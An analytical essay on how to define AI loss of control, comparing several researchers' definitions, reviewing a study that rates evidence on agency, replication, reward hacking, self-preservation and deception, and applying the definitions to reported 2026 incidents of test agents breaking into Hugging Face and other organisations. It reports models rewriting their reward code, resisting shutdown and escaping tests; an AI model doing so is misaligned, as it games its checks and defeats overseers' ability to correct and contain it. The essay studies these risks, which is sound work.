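Control comes in degrees, and it matters who has it and at what level. A delivery company doesn't control how a driver steers, but it can control whether parcels arrive on time. More control at one level can also mean less at another. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Di Nucci's "control paradox" and give the example of a manager who restricts skilled employees so tightly that they can't find the best solution to a problem. This is another reason to doubt that any control one party has must be control the other lacks.

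Chin and colleagues also accept that nobody ever has absolute control. No goal is certain, no control loop is perfect, no system has a response to everything, and anyone who works through other people delegates some power to them. Yampolskiy treats this lack of certainty as a reason to call AI uncontrollable, while Chin and colleagues consider it normal for anyone in control of anything.

On their view, people can lose some control to AI systems far below superintelligence, because the AI doesn't have to gain control for people to lose it. When Air Canada's chatbot issued discounts that went against company policy, the company lost a little control over its prices, even though the chatbot had no goal of gaining control. In the case of the editor whose journal receives too many fake papers, the programs that wrote them may have done exactly what their users asked. If so, she wouldn't regain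 control of her journal even if every AI obeyed its users perfectly.

Conversely, Chin and colleagues think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If so, a proof that people can't control an AI wouldn't by itself show that they can't reach their goals. The argument would need a further step about how the AI affects those goals.

### What "plausible" and "reliably" leave open

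Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A goal that breaks the laws of physics is not plausible, and nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. In less extreme cases, plausibility depends on who the entity is and what resources it has. For most of history, sending someone to the moon was not a plausible goal, but by the middle of the twentieth century it was.

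AI could also make goals implausible. Suppose a village would plausibly attempt ten projects and succeed at nine. A machine then takes over its water and roads, which puts seven projects out of reach, including the one that would have failed. The villagers succeed at the remaining three, so their success rate rises from 90% to 100%, although they achieve three things instead of nine. If they adjust their ambitions to what the machine leaves possible, they can always achieve the goals they set.

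Chin and colleagues wouldn't call this full control. They count losing the ability to set goals in one domain as a partial loss of control, and replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as another way to lose it. But to judge the village this way, we have to compare its goals with its earlier ones. The definition therefore works better for judging whether someone has *lost* control than for checking a claim that they have it now. A government that says it is in control of AI should have to name its goals in advance, so that it can't drop the ones it fails to reach.

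The same looseness can make it too easy to dismiss an impossibility argument. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can keep a superintelligence safe forever, then doing so is not a plausible goal, and people who fail at it may still be in control by this definition. Because the definition excludes whatever is out of reach, it can make control look secure, unlike Haider's, which demands everything and so makes control impossible.

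The vagueness of "reliably" is a simpler problem, because a number can fix it. Chin and colleagues mention equipment that should work 95% of the time. That allows about 18 days of failure a year, which may be tolerable for a lift but not for the cooling system of a nuclear reactor. Nobody would say that humanity reliably survives if its chance of surviving each year were 95%. The definition allows people to set a stricter standard, but we learn very little from the claim that "we are in control" unless it comes with a rate.

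### The evidence from experiments

Uuk and colleagues use Yampolskiy's four kinds of control to define loss of control as a failure of implicit control or of aligned control, which they call "intention-based". When this happens, they write, developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" an AI system's behaviour.

The paper excludes explicit control because literal obedience is unsafe and no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders". It excludes delegated control because that would itself lead to loss of control. The first exclusion is hard to justify, because an AI that ignores an order to stop is surely a central case of lost control, and the paper studies resistance to shutdown. The second exclusion leaves out most passive loss of control, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

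The phrase "predict or steer" is ambiguous. If P means that developers can predict the AI and S that they can steer it, their definition could mean either of these:

¬(P ∨ S)
¬P ∨ ¬S

Under the first, developers lose control only if they can do neither, while under the second, failing at one is enough. By that standard, Deep Blue was out of control because its developers couldn't predict its moves. Uuk and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by studying only AIs that seek power and resist correction, since losing control of these would be the hardest to recover from.

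The definition also takes the developer's point of view, which the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition does not. If thieves stole a model and directed it perfectly, the developer could no longer steer the stolen copy, but it would still be under the thieves' control.

Uuk and colleagues chose 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI escape control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its results could apply outside the experiment. If a study was insufficient in any of these respects, they called its evidence "speculative". If it mostly warranted caution, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result. A study could support "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" only if it was reasonable in most respects. Some studies covered several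 properties, so there were 25 judgements.

| Property | What it means | Judgements | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans autonomously | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
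| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and whether it is being tested | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs to achieve a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely". A study of reward hacking shows how the evidence can be striking but weak. Researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that determined their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training didn't eliminate it. Still, nobody knows whether it would happen without that unusual series of tasks.

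In a study of self-preservation, 16 models facing shutdown in a crisis acted to preserve themselves. But the scenario left harmful action as the only way to protect their goal, so they may just have been solving the problem they were given. The two studies of replication contradict each other, and the only study of goal misgeneralisation may have measured something other than goal misgeneralisation.

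The scoring involves judgement, so Uuk and colleagues checked how much the results would change with other raters. Stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative. More generous ones would have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible and the other six weakly plausible. Strategic deception was the only property that remained at least weakly plausible in every version.

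Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible" too, but this conclusion fits their premises badly. They say that the literature treats these properties as necessary for loss of control. If an AI can't escape control without situational awareness, then

Pr(loss of control) ≤ Pr(situational awareness)

and evidence against the second is also evidence against the first. They do warn that they have no model of how the properties combine, and that their label only summarises the evidence for each of them.

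The finding on situational awareness may also be out of date. Uuk and colleagues assessed studies of systems available up to mid-2025. The main problem with the positive results was that a model might recognise a test because it had memorised it. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". They may still do so partly from memory, but that too would make tests harder to trust.

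No study received the top score for how well its results apply outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues doubt that any study of the most dangerous properties ever could, because researchers can't responsibly give an AI access to real companies to see whether it breaks into their systems.

### Agents that left the test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, it discovered about a week after the break-in that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Anthropic, another developer, disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

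Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control depends on the definition.

| Definition | Was it a loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Outside anyone's control, "no clear path" back | Probably not, though the path was hardly clear until OpenAI knew that the agents were its own |
| Outside anyone's control, return "extremely costly or impossible" | No, if containing the agents ended the matter |
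| The European code | In part, because OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably but could still shut them down |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for OpenAI, which failed to keep its test isolated, and for Hugging Face, which failed to keep intruders out, but not for humanity |
| Uuk and colleagues, in general | Yes, because the developer failed to steer its agents |
| Uuk and colleagues, power-seeking AI only | Unclear, since breaking in doesn't show that the agents sought power or would have resisted correction |
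| Haider's complete control | No, because nobody had complete control to begin with |

The same largely applies to the Anthropic cases. The *International AI Safety Report* had observed in February that models which undermined oversight in the laboratory typically failed in basic ways or got caught. The agents at Hugging Face succeeded before OpenAI caught them. Their success weakens one reason for thinking that loss of control was still far off, although the break-in doesn't meet the report's definition of it.

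Definitions that depend on recovery are also difficult to apply during an incident. In the week before OpenAI identified its agents, nobody could have known whether regaining control would be easy, extremely costly or impossible. Under the definitions in Chin et al. and Uuk et al., OpenAI had lost some control as soon as the agents left the test.
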